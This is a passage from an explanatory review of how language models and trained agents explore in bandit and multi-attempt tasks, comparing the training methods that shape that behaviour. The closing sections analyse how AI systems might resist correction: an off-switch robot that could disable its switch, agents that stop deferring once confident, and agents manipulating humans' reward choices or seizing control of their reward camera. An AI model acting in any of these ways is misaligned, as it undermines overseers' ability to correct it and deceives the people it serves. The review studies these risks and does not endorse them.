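OLMo also failed to try the alternatives when the names were uninformative random strings, so trust in the names can't explain this failure. Its regret was 0.47 in both the farm and clothing scenarios, close to the 0.5 that would result from picking one arm at random and staying with it. It fell to 0.29 when the prompt said that the task was a bandit problem. This suggests that OLMo had learned something about how to explore but did not apply it when the same problem was presented as a farm or clothing scenario.

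The sign of the reward also mattered. When the average rewards were −25, −50 and −75, the models explored more than with positive rewards, unless they were already trying every arm. Austin and colleagues also ran a test in which they forced the first choice and varied its reward between −2 and 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms after a reward below zero, while Gemini showed this effect only with general-knowledge names in the clothing scenario. The researchers suggest that the models have learned to expect positive rewards. If so, a negative reward would be disappointing and a positive one might seem good enough, even though the differences between the arms were the same. This too could follow from Bayesian reasoning with a particular prior, but that prior would suit some reward scales much better than others.

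Warnings only partly reduced the influence of names. A warning that the names might be misleading slightly increased exploration, and adding an instruction to explore increased it much more. The extra exploration usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. The size of the effect varied widely between models and scenarios.

### Tests of newer models

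Other researchers add exploration without changing the model's weights. *DORA Explorer* (2026) controls a language model's choices with a parameter that rises during the run, so the model explores more at first and exploits more later. The paper tests this method on bandits like those Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, and compares it with greedy rules, UCB and Thompson sampling, but not with a Bayes-optimal policy. A fixed schedule can account for the length of the run, but it doesn't by itself adjust to how much a particular learner still has to find out.

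There is little evidence on recent models. Harris and Slivkins included GPT-5.2 in their exploitation tests, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a smaller model built for speed. A brief search found no bandit tests of the flagship models released in autumn 2026. GPT-4's high rate of suffix failures is therefore best read as a result about a 2023 model, and it is unknown whether the newest models still fail this way.

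## Language models trained to explore

Further training can teach a language model to explore, either by copying a bandit algorithm, as in Algorithm Distillation, or by learning from reward across many tasks, as in RL². A pretrained model has an advantage over the networks used in those methods because it can read a description of the task and may already be able to write out the UCB formula. However, training may not get it to act on that knowledge.

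### Copying UCB

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) built BanditBench, a set of bandit problems described in ordinary language. Sixteen were standard bandits with 5 or 20 arms, named as videos or items of clothing, and rewards that were either 0-or-1 or Gaussian. In two others, the model recommended one of 10 or 30 films to a different user each round. The rewards were based on real film ratings, and the prompt included five numbers that summarized the user's tastes.

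Nie and colleagues recorded UCB's choices on the easiest and hardest standard bandits (50 runs of each) and on the film task (200 runs). They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the history, using the same loss as Algorithm Distillation. Some versions received the raw history, while others received the two numbers UCB calculates for each arm, its estimated reward and its exploration bonus.

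Nie and colleagues scored each combination of model and method by its win rate. They compared it with every other combination over 30 runs of each problem, and counted a win when the difference in reward was statistically significant.

| Model and prompt | Standard bandits | Film task |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, raw history | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Flash, UCB's numbers in the prompt | 32.2% | 46.4% |
| Flash trained on UCB, raw history | 65.6% | 28.6% |
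| Flash trained on UCB, UCB's numbers in the prompt | 28.3% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best result without training | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| UCB (LinUCB for films) | 90.6% | 96.4% |

(The paper's text attributes the 28.3% to a summary of the history instead of UCB's numbers.)

The 89.3% on the film task is weak evidence of learned exploration because the prompt included UCB's numbers, and the model only had to add two of them for each film and pick the highest sum. The 65.6% on standard bandits is more informative because the model had to work from raw results. Training also transferred to harder problems. After training only on easy five-arm bandits, Flash won 48.4% of comparisons on hard 20-arm bandits, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model with a summary.

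Showing Flash five UCB runs in the prompt, without changing its weights, raised its win rate on standard bandits to 50.2%. But Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with the examples than with its best ordinary prompt, especially on films.

A win rate doesn't measure how far a learner is from optimal, because it depends on which competitors are in the comparison. Training a model to imitate UCB also limits how close to optimal it can get, since even a perfect copy wouldn't account for how many pulls remain.

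### The gap between knowing and doing

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why language models explore badly and whether training on reward helps. They used BanditBench problems with 50 pulls and Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B).

With ten arms, the 9B and 27B models tried 65% of the arms on average and the 2B model tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. Most of them hardly tried any new arms after the first ten pulls. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%.

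Trying only 65% of the arms may be enough. Suppose that the average rewards of ten arms are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that one pull reveals an arm's average exactly. After the first of 50 pulls, a Bayes-optimal learner tries another arm only if the first one's average is below 0.875. At that value, trying another arm lowers the expected reward on the next pull by 0.375 and raises the expected total over the remaining 48 pulls by 48 × 0.125²/2, which is also 0.375. By this calculation, the learner tries about 5.8 of the ten arms on average. The rewards in the experiment were noisy, so its optimum was different, but an optimal learner can still leave many arms untried in a short run.

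Regret is better evidence that the models explored too little. With ten arms, the models' regret stayed well above UCB's. But with 20 arms, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB after 50 pulls. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short run. UCB takes 20 of the 50 pulls to try every arm once, which can be wasteful when the run really does end after 50.

Schmied and colleagues also gave the models histories in which one arm appeared many times in a row. The smallest model (2B) chose that arm 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it was greedy instead.

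To separate knowledge from action, the researchers asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's value and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the same arm as the real algorithm. This was true in 87% of cases. But the model chose the arm with the highest UCB value in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it made what Schmied and colleagues call a greedy choice. (The figures appear to be shares of all choices, which would make the greedy share about 67% of the cases with correct reasoning. The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

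A greedy choice here means the arm with the highest UCB value among those already tried. It can differ from UCB's choice only when UCB selects an untried arm, so the gap between knowing and doing consists mainly of a failure to try new arms. This clearly violates the instructions, but its effect on reward is less clear, since trying every arm may itself be the wrong strategy for 50 pulls.

### What reward training changed

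Schmied and colleagues next used rewards to train the 2B and 9B models. The models wrote their reasoning before each choice, and training reinforced the reasoning and the choice together. Training credited each choice with all later rewards in the run, so it could in principle reinforce exploratory choices for the information they provided. It also penalized answers that did not name a valid arm.

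Regret fell for both models. After 30,000 updates, the 2B model tried about 12 percentage points more of the arms than before, although its coverage fell during the first 10,000 updates and rose only later. This would fit Norman and Clune's account, in which exploring doesn't help until a network has learned to use what it finds, but Schmied and colleagues did not test that explanation. The 2B model also copied the most frequent arm less often. With up to ten repetitions in the history, the share of such choices fell from 70% to 35%, but it remained high after many repetitions.

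The models still explored too little after training, so the researchers tried several remedies. Adding a reward of 1 during training each time the model tried a new arm raised coverage from about 50% to 70% and brought regret closer to UCB's. This bonus rewards novelty whether or not the information is useful, so the higher coverage doesn't show that the model learned the value of information. Forcing the model to try every arm at the start had the largest effect, and the 27B model then came close to UCB even without further training. It could evidently choose well among arms it had tried, but didn't try enough of them on its own.

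Written reasoning mattered as much as the reward. A 2B model trained without written reasoning barely matched an untrained model that reasoned. Doubling the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model to about the level of the trained 9B model. Models trained to imitate 32,000 UCB runs had about the same regret as UCB, with or without written reasoning.

### Three reward signals and a supervised teacher

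Imitation and reward training can produce similar regret but different ways of exploring. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Chen and colleagues who tested the Decision-Pretrained Transformer) compared the two directly. They trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5 on five-arm bandits with 50 pulls and tested them over 300 pulls. The prompt gave the number of pulls and average reward for each arm, and the model reasoned before choosing.

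They used four kinds of training:

- The original reward was simply what the chosen arm paid, with a discount factor of 0.95 per pull.
- The strategic reward used the arms' true averages, which the training program knows. It was 1 for the best arm, 0 for the worst and proportionally in between for the others.
- The matching reward was 1 if the model chose the same arm as UCB would from the same history, and 0 otherwise.
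- Supervised training showed the model 32,000 examples of UCB's choices with the calculation written out.

Chen and colleagues say that the strategic reward makes training less noisy without changing the optimal policy. That is true within a single task, but the strategic reward rescales rewards differently in different tasks, which changes how much each task counts. Suppose a safe arm gives 0.5, and an unknown arm gives 1 in 40% of tasks and 0.4 in the rest. For a single pull, the unknown arm has the higher expected reward, at 0.64, but the safe arm has the higher expected strategic reward because it is the best arm in 60% of tasks. A learner that perfectly optimized the strategic reward would therefore not always be Bayes-optimal for the original reward.

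The table shows the 7B model's results on the kind of bandit it trained on, where both the arms' average rewards and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Each row covers 64 runs. The last column gives the share of runs in which the learner never chose the best arm from round 50 on (suffix failures).

| Learner | Average reward, 50 pulls | Average reward, 300 pulls | Best arm chosen, 300 pulls | Suffix failures |
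|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0.0% |
| Original reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| Strategic reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1% | 3.1% |
| Matching reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| Supervised on UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |

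All four kinds of training greatly improved reward. The untrained model kept spreading its pulls over the arms, so it had no suffix failures but earned the lowest reward in the table.

The original reward is the one for which the theory predicts Bayes-optimal exploration. Yet over 50 pulls, the length used in training, the model trained on it averaged 0.81, while the greedy policy averaged 0.91. The Bayes-optimal policy must do at least as well as the greedy one on average over the training distribution, so the trained model was probably well short of optimal. Duan and colleagues found a similar problem with RL², which could represent a better policy than the one it learned through reward training.

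The matching reward is easier to learn from because it shows immediately whether each choice was right. This mattered more for the 3B model, which chose the best arm 33% of the time before training, 49% after training with the original reward and 71% after training with the matching reward. Supervised training raised this to 81%, about the same as UCB. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model of similar size to explore through reward alone, but they used random training data that kept including every arm.

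### The altered UCB formula

The 7B model trained on the matching reward chose the best arm more often than UCB, the algorithm it was supposed to copy. It also abandoned the best arm more often. Its reasoning shows how both could happen. The version of UCB that it was rewarded for matching gives each arm the score

average reward + C × √(ln t / N)

where t is the total number of pulls so far, N is the number of pulls of that arm, and C was 0.5. In 98% of its answers, the trained model instead wrote

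average reward + C × √(ln(N + 1) / N)

This replaces the total number of pulls with a quantity that depends only on the arm itself, so a neglected arm's bonus no longer grows as the learner pulls other arms.

Suppose one arm has averaged 0.3 over two pulls, and the learner is now pulling another arm that averages 0.9. With C at 0.5, the real formula gives the first arm a bonus of 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300, and UCB returns to it at about round 70. The altered formula always gives it a bonus of 0.37, so its score stays at 0.67 and the learner never returns to it. If the first arm was the best one and its two early results were unlucky, the run becomes a suffix failure.

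The model did not follow its altered formula exactly. It often made arithmetic mistakes, and in one printed example it left out the square root. When its choice differed from the formula's, it picked the arm with the highest average reward more than 86% of the time. On bandits with 0-or-1 rewards, training produced another version of the formula, with a bonus of C/√N, which also never grows for a neglected arm.

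Chen and colleagues attribute the change partly to how often UCB is itself greedy. It chose the arm with the highest average in 83% of the first 50 pulls and 95% of all 300. A model given UCB's own histories can therefore earn most of the reward for matching its choices without learning when to explore. The correct formula appeared early in training, but often with wrong arithmetic. The researchers suspect that training penalized the formula when arithmetic errors led to wrong choices.

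### Is the greedier policy a mistake?

The greedier policy receives a lower matching reward, which is highest when every choice agrees with UCB, however long the run is. Chen and colleagues set the discount factor between pulls to zero for this reward, so the model had no incentive to stop exploring when few pulls remained.

If the measure is reward from the arms, the answer depends on the length of the run. The plain greedy policy did as well as UCB over 50 pulls, and the model with the altered formula did slightly better than UCB over 300 (1.05 against 1.04 per pull). These averages include the losses from suffix failures. UCB's growing bonus suits endless runs better than short ones, so the altered formula may be closer to optimal in these runs. Like UCB's formula, it does not depend on how many pulls remain, so any improvement comes from exploring less overall, not from better timing.

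The difference in failures is also uncertain, because the rates of 7.8% and 3.1% represent only five and two runs out of 64. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 44% of the time. The formula is a better reason than the counts to expect more failures, because it has nothing to bring the learner back to a neglected arm.

Those failures would eventually matter more in longer runs. If the abandoned arm yields 0.3 more reward per pull than its replacement, three extra failures in 64 runs lower the average reward by about 0.014 per pull for as long as the runs continue, while the reward UCB loses per pull to its extra exploration shrinks over time. The greedier model could lose its small lead within a few hundred more pulls, but the lead and the failure rates are too uncertain to say when.

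Without a Bayes-optimal baseline for runs of 50 and 300 pulls, we can't tell how close either policy is to the optimum.

The trained models did less well on some other bandits. They generally did well with ten arms, and when the average rewards and the noise grew together. When only the noise grew, good arms became harder to identify and the models' greedy tendencies led to poor results, with the model trained on the original reward beginning to show a slight advantage. More noise makes early results less reliable, so a learner should be slower to give up on an arm, and the trained models did not adjust enough. However, these noisier bandits were outside their training distribution, so an exact Bayesian learner with the same prior could have failed too.

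A model trained with supervision on rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic errors when adding negative numbers. It also often chose an arm other than the one with the highest UCB value it had calculated. It did this 78% of the time on one set of Gaussian bandits, 89% when the average reward was 1 lower, and 44% when it was 1 higher. This resembles the gap between knowing and doing in Gemma 2, except that this model's calculations were often wrong too.

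### Training across repeated attempts

Many tasks for language agents take a long series of actions and end in success or failure, whereas a bandit gives a reward after every pull. Yulun Jiang and colleagues designed LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, for such tasks. LaMer gives the agent up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting state. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The reflection and the record of the attempt stay in its context, and its weights don't change between attempts.

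If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, each discounted for the steps taken within the attempt, LaMer maximizes

J = E[g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃]

where γ is the discount between attempts. An action in the first attempt gets credit for the later reward in that attempt, plus γg₂ + γ²g₃. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats every attempt separately, so a failed attempt earns nothing for what it revealed. LaMer also trains the reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows.

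Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with γ set to 0.6. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. In MineSweeper, it uncovers a grid while avoiding hidden mines. In Webshop, it searches a simulated shopping site for a product that fits a description.

Ordinary reinforcement learning used 24 independent attempts at each task per update. LaMer used eight sequences of three attempts, so both used the same number. LaMer still took about twice as long to train, because the attempts in a sequence can't run in parallel.

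The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary method, which used the same optimization algorithm. The figures are success rates, and "memory" means the agent could see its earlier attempts and reflections at test time.

| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | Ordinary RL with memory, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
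| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 60.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 89.1% |

After three attempts, LaMer led by 11.8 points in Sokoban, 19.3 in MineSweeper and 13.9 in Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The comparison is fairer when the ordinary agent also has memory, because otherwise only LaMer has information about why earlier attempts failed. With memory for both, LaMer led by 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points. But the ordinary agent had never trained with this memory, so part of LaMer's lead may come from learning to write and use reflections rather than from better exploration.

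In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning without memory on the first attempt but much better by the third, as expected of an agent that gives up early success to gain information. The success rates after one, two and three attempts imply that, ignoring the discount within attempts, LaMer's policy scores higher than the memoryless policy on LaMer's own objective if γ is above about 0.36 in MineSweeper and 0.33 in Webshop. Training used a γ of 0.6.

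LaMer's first attempts may also have been weaker because it had less practice at them. It trained on only eight per update, while the ordinary agent trained on 24. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer did better even on the first attempt, at 47.7% against 39.1%. It still had a large lead after three attempts, with no sign that it had given up early success to get it.

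In Sokoban, the agent can see the whole board, so a perfect planner would learn nothing from a failed attempt. LaMer's gain there must therefore come from correcting its own planning mistakes. The same ability could explain part of its gain in the other two tasks.

The variety of the agents' behaviour gives more direct evidence about exploration. When the researchers sampled many attempts at the same task, the untrained model varied most, LaMer less, and the ordinary trained agent least. The untrained model rarely succeeded, so variety isn't valuable in itself. But an agent that repeats nearly the same moves gains little from another attempt, which helps explain why the ordinary agent's success rate in Webshop rose by less than two points between the first attempt and the third.

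### The discount and the memory

The discount experiment tests LaMer's explanation more directly, because raising γ gives early attempts more credit for later success. Intermediate values such as 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper did better at 0.9. The score counted success on any of three attempts, so with perfect optimization a γ of 1 would fit it best in every task. Lower values worked better in Sokoban and Webshop, which suggests that training limited performance. Credit from later attempts is a noisy signal about an early action, and a lower γ reduces both the noise and the incentive to explore.

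The agents also did not use their memory optimally. With only reflections in memory, LaMer's success rate after three attempts was 80.5% in MineSweeper and 92.8% in Webshop, higher than when the memory also contained the full record of earlier attempts. Extra records would never harm an ideal Bayesian learner, but a short reflection may be easier for a language model to act on. Removing reflections lowered the success rate most in Sokoban, from 55.9% to 34.8%.

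LaMer's advantage carried over to related tasks. It kept a lead of about 10 points over ordinary reinforcement learning on the hardest Sokoban boards and about 5 points in the hardest MineSweeper games. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained agents on four types of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded in 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and in 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The test chores share rooms, objects and actions with the training chores, so the results are weak evidence of how well LaMer would explore an unfamiliar kind of environment.

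### Learning from a model's own successes

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced Paprika, a training method aimed mainly at transfer between quite different tasks. They used ten groups of tasks that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a customer-service problem. Most of these have no known algorithm like UCB to copy, so Llama 3.1 8B had to generate its own training examples.

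For most tasks, the model made 20 attempts with settings that encouraged variety. Tajwar and colleagues kept the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns and paired it with a randomly chosen worse one. They first trained the model to imitate the successful attempts and then to prefer the better attempt in each pair. The final dataset contained about 22,500 examples.

Training a model to imitate successful attempts can teach it to explore. As a simplified example, suppose that the model asks a useful question in 20% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those. In the other 80%, it guesses immediately and succeeds 10% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 20 succeed, and 12 of those begin with the question. A model that imitates the successes will therefore ask the question 60% of the time. Training reinforces the question because it makes later success more likely, without any separate reward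 for gaining information.

One round of this training doesn't produce the best policy, which is to always ask. It can also reward luck, since a reckless guess that happens to be right succeeds fastest. It also needs a model that already explores well some of the time, a limitation Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge.

Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% relative to its original value. To test transfer, the researchers left out one group at a time during training and tested the model on it. The success rate rose on every left-out group they report, though only minimally on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. Performance on standard tests of general ability hardly changed.

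In one of these tests, the model had 20 pulls of a bandit and then had to name the best arm. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%, although it had never seen a bandit in training. Only the final answer counted, so the model gave up no reward by exploring. The improvement could come from choosing more informative pulls, interpreting the results better, or both. The result doesn't show that the model would balance exploration against reward in an ordinary bandit. Tasks where the goal is to succeed in the fewest turns, such as twenty questions, are closer to that problem because each extra question counts against the model.

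### Later methods

Research in 2026 has mostly extended training across repeated attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes LaMer as learning to explore in early attempts and use the results in later ones. *MAGE* applies this idea to games against other agents. Training uses a pool of different opponents, but the agent faces the same one for a series of episodes so that it has time to learn how that opponent plays. The reward comes from the final episode, so the agent can lose early games without a direct penalty if this helps it win the last one. This encourages more exploration than scoring every game.

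*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* gives another reason to make attempts in sequence. A model that searches for an answer several times in parallel can make the same mistake every time, because no attempt can use the results of the others. In the paper's method, each attempt can use what earlier ones found, which reduces repeated searches.

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) uses two models: an actor that attempts a batch of tasks, and a reflector that reads the results and writes new instructions for the actor's next batch. Each of the reflector's actions is a whole set of instructions, so it could in principle try an instruction mainly to learn from the result. The paper tests this setup on ALFWorld and on MiniHack, a set of dungeon-exploration games. In both, as in LaMer's tasks, the optimal policy is much harder to calculate than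 in a bandit.

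## What the evidence implies about exploration incentives in trained systems

Training by reward favours an exploratory action only if its result could change a later choice that affects reward within the credit horizon. The credit horizon is how far into the future rewards count when an action is evaluated during training.

### When information is worth paying for

In the safe-arm problem with two pulls, an optimally trained agent tries the unknown arm first when the safe arm gives 0.52 but not when it gives 0.8, although it knows equally little about the unknown arm in both versions. When the safe arm gives 0.8, even a success would raise the unknown arm's expected reward to only 2/3, so the agent would take the safe arm next whatever the result. Trying the unknown arm first would therefore have zero value of information and would reduce expected reward by 0.3.

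Longer runs can make the trial worthwhile. The unknown arm's success rate exceeds 0.8 in one task out of five, by 0.1 on average, so even knowing that rate exactly would add only 0.02 per later pull. The trial gives up 0.3 in expected reward, so it can't be worthwhile in a run of 16 pulls or fewer. But in a run of 80 pulls, an agent that pulls the unknown arm until its first failure, and then switches to the safe arm for good, gets slightly more on average than the 64 it would get from the safe arm alone.

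A short credit horizon can remove this incentive even when the run is long enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 per pull, all later pulls combined carry at most the weight of nine immediate pulls, so perfect knowledge of the arm is worth at most 0.18. Training then favours not trying the arm, even in a run of 80 pulls. An observer who weighted every pull equally would say that the agent explores too little, although it does what its training objective rewards.

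The same reasoning applies to information that matters to people but does not affect reward. Suppose a coding agent could check whether a file has a backup before deleting it. If losing the file never affects reward, the check earns no credit, and if it takes time, training favours skipping it. A penalty for lost files would create an incentive to check if it arrived within the credit horizon.

Training on an objective that favours exploration doesn't guarantee that a network will explore. RL², for example, failed to explore in Norman and Clune's tasks. A network may also keep exploring when exploration no longer helps, because training only tested its responses to the histories that came up.

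### A prior carried into new conditions

An agent that has learned to explore well uses its training distribution as a prior when deployed. For example, if it has three pulls and the safe arm gives 0.58 per pull, it tries the unknown arm first, because exploring is worthwhile whenever the safe arm gives less than 0.591. Its expected total is 1.76, slightly more than the 1.74 from always taking the safe arm.

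Now suppose that in deployment each pull of the unknown arm has a 5% chance of losing 10 instead of producing its usual result, and that no training task contained such a loss. On average the first pull is worth

0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.025

which is 0.605 less than the safe arm gives. Even an arm that otherwise always succeeded would average only 0.45 per pull, so an agent that knew of the danger would never pull it. The trained agent starts with the unknown arm and repeats it after every success. It suffers the loss in about 9% of runs.

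Experience in deployment comes too late to prevent this, because nothing unusual happens on 95% of first pulls and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Giving the danger a probability of a little over 2% would have been enough, because the agent would then have expected more reward from the safe arm.

Training environments often penalize exploratory mistakes only lightly. On one Frozen Lake map, the agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained spent about 9% of its time steps in holes early in a task and 2% by the middle. These figures cover only ten trials, but they illustrate the kind of mistake an agent can make without much loss when a fall forfeits one episode's reward. Training under those conditions gives a policy no incentive to be more careful where a fall does lasting damage.

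An inherited prior can also cause too little exploration. An agent trained only on runs of two pulls would take a safe arm paying 0.58, because it explores only when the safe arm pays less than 0.556. If it kept that threshold in longer runs, it would miss exploration that the extra pulls had made worthwhile.

### Pessimism and its price

One proposed remedy is to plan for the worst case instead of the average. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that assigns probabilities to many world-models, each a complete account of how actions lead to observations and rewards. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

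In the example above, suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to the ordinary version of the problem and 1% to the dangerous one. A Bayes-optimal agent would still try the unknown arm. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.995 considers both versions and compares each policy's worst case, which is about 0.81 for exploring and 1.74 for the safe arm, so it takes the safe arm. With β = 0.95, the ordinary version has enough probability on its own, so the agent ignores the dangerous version and explores.

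Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. For any such event, they consider a world-model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can distinguish this model from the truth beforehand. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands the choice to a mentor. The guarantee holds with probability at least

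1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the prior probability of that imagined model. If w is one in a thousand, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.99995. Designers don't have to describe the event in advance, which is the main attraction of the approach.

The agent explores less as a result. Suppose it treats every possible success rate of the unknown arm as a separate world-model. With a uniform belief, any set of models that covers 95% of the rates includes some at or below 0.05. A sure reward of just 0.06 would then keep the agent from trying the arm, whereas a Bayes-optimal learner with three pulls would try it even if the sure reward were as high as 0.591. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and beneficial events, so the agent's caution works against an unprecedented cure as much as an unprecedented disaster.

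The mentor, who may be a human, makes up for some of this loss. At each step the agent draws a possible world and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs, much as Thompson sampling does. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's expected return in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case expected return by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

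The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5, and the agent learns to pick the better action more than half the time. But these performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach that performance. The agent is also impractical to compute unless its set of world-models is very simple, and the guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes.

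A further difficulty for trained networks is that pessimism helps only if the set of world-models includes the danger. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. A network trained like RL² has no such list, only the prior implicit in its training tasks. If those tasks never contained a severe loss, taking the worst case over them gives no protection against one. Adding rare, severe losses to the training tasks would be a cruder remedy, covering only the kinds of loss that designers thought to include.

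### Asking which goal is right

An agent can also be uncertain about the reward itself. Suppose one of two goals is right, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for pursuing it and 0 for pursuing the other. If the agent is 60% sure of one goal, pursuing it at once earns 0.6 on average. A reliable answer would raise this to 1, so the agent should give up as much as 0.4 in reward to ask. If it is 99% sure, it should give up at most 0.01.

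| Confidence in the likelier goal | Price worth paying for a certain answer | Price worth paying for an answer that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0 |

The zeros have the same cause as in the safe-arm problem at 0.8. An agent that is 99% sure would still be about 92% sure after a contrary answer from someone who is right 90% of the time, so it would not change its choice.

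An agent should give up more reward for an answer when more decisions depend on it. If it is 99% sure of its goal but has 100 tasks to do under that goal, it should give up as much as 1 unit of reward to know the goal for certain. For the agent to learn to ask, training must also credit the question with reward from those later tasks. If training scores each of an assistant's replies separately, a clarifying question earns nothing and a guess earns 0.6, so training favours guessing even when the user would gladly have answered.

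### Deference to an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the value of information to shutdown. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know for certain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to maximize U. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, and the robot's incentive to wait is then

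Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the expected value of letting the human decide, minus the highest expected value the robot can get by acting alone. It is never negative, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

If an action has a 60% chance of helping by 1 and otherwise harms by 1, acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. Waiting to learn whether it would help, and acting only if so, is worth 0.6. The incentive to wait is therefore 0.4, which is also the most reward worth giving up to ask first. If the chance of helping is 99%, the incentive is 0.01.

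The incentive also depends on the human's judgment. In this example, waiting is better than acting only when the human's probability of deciding correctly exceeds the robot's own confidence, so a robot that is 99% sure defers only to a human who is right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* models beliefs as bell curves and human errors with a simple formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both assumptions typically unrealistic, extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

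In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was sharper when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

A common objection is that deference ends once the agent has learned enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an article on the website Arbital that calls this the "problem of fully updated deference". This can happen quickly. Suppose an agent starts at 60% for goal A and makes four observations, each three times as likely under A as under B. Its confidence rises to 99.2%, and the value of asking falls from 0.4 to 0.008.

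If the agent's beliefs are sound, this is harmless, because a well-informed agent rarely needs correction. The objection matters when the true goal is neither A nor B. The observations may still fit A better than B, so the agent becomes confident in a wrong goal and loses its incentive to accept correction when correction would be most useful. This is another case of the inherited-prior problem, because the agent's beliefs about its goal leave out the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

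Asking a human which goal to pursue can also go wrong if the answer determines what the agent will earn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, find that agents that learn their reward function while optimizing for it may manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 0.9 on an easy goal and 0.5 on a hard one, and the human is equally likely to choose either. The agent earns 0.7 on average if it asks neutrally, but 0.9 if it steers the human towards the easy goal. An agent that treats the answer as evidence about a fixed goal gains nothing by steering, because an answer it caused is not evidence about that goal.

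### Testing where reward comes from

An agent may also be uncertain about what physically produces its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne analysed this case in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), and Cohen and Hutter give an example in their article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera reads. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera image, so the agent can't tell from experience which one future rewards will follow. It could find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently advanced rational agent should run this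 test if doing so doesn't risk much reward. It would then learn that reward follows the camera, and would concentrate on controlling what the camera sees.

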